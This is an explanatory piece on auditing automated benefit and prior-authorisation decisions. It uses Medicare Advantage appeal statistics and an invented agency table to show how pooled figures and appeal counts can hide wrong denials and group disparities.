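KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. The insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 9.6% of all denials.

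The figures don't show how many denials would have been reversed if everyone had appealed. The overall reversal rate would stay at 9.6% if none of the unappealed denials were reversed, and rise to 97.9% if all of them were. People with strong cases and determined doctors are more likely to appeal, so the success rate among those who appealed is probably higher than it would have been among the rest.

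A random sample supports this. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of 250 prior authorisation denials made by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. About 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 81.7%, though the two figures are from different years and measure slightly different things. An appeal can succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document, even if the first decision was reasonable given the information the insurer had.

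The error rate can also be very high even when few people appeal. In Michigan, most people with computer-only fraud findings against them never appealed, but 85% of those findings were later reversed.

Counts of successful appeals can also mislead when they are used to compare groups. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 people in each of two groups. In the first, 40 people appeal and 32 win. In the second, 10 appeal and 8 win. This leaves 68 people in the first group and 92 in the second with a wrong denial, yet the first group has four times as many successful appeals, which could suggest that the insurer treats it worse. If the insurer retrained its software on the corrected records, the software would learn from 32 corrected denials in the first group but only 8 in the second.

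### What an audit should report

A useful audit reports each zone and each group separately, because totals can hide a problem, as the pooled pymetrics figures did. The table is an invented example for a benefits agency with 10,000 claims from each of two groups. The agency measures errors by blind review of a random sample, or of every case where there are few:

| Zone | Group | Claims | Decisions found wrong | Median wait | Slowest tenth waited at least | Overrides |
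|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | E | 9,000 | 1% | Same day | 1 day | 0.1% |
| Automatic payment | F | 8,000 | 1% | Same day | 1 day | 0.5% |
| Human review | E | 900 | 10% | 3 days | 10 days | 30% |
| Human review | F | 1,800 | 10% | 8 days | 45 days | 12% |
| Automatic block | E | 100 | 20% | Same day | 1 day | 5% |
| Automatic block | F | 200 | 40% | Same day | 1 day | 2.5% |

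The agency could truthfully report an overall error rate of 2.7%. But it wrongly blocked 80 people from group F and 20 from group E, and members of group F whose claims went to review waited much longer.

Staff overrode the score's approval and stopped payments five times as often for group F. No test of the software would show this difference, because it comes from the staff. A count of reversed blocks would also miss it and suggest equal treatment, because staff reversed five automatic blocks in each group.

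In the review band, reviewers overrode the score less often for group F, but they made no more mistakes about that group than about others, so the lower override rate probably isn't a sign of automation bias. An override rate is hard to interpret without the error rate.

Since 2026, US rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers and some other health plans to publish the shares of prior authorisation requests that they approve, deny, and approve after an appeal, along with average and median decision times. The plans don't have to separate these figures by patient group or by whether software made the decision, so if most patients get fast automatic approvals, the figures can obscure long waits for the rest.

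If an agency calculates waiting times only from finished cases, it leaves out people whose reviews never end, and it misses more of them as the backlog grows. The audit should therefore also count the open cases in each group and report how long those people have waited so far.
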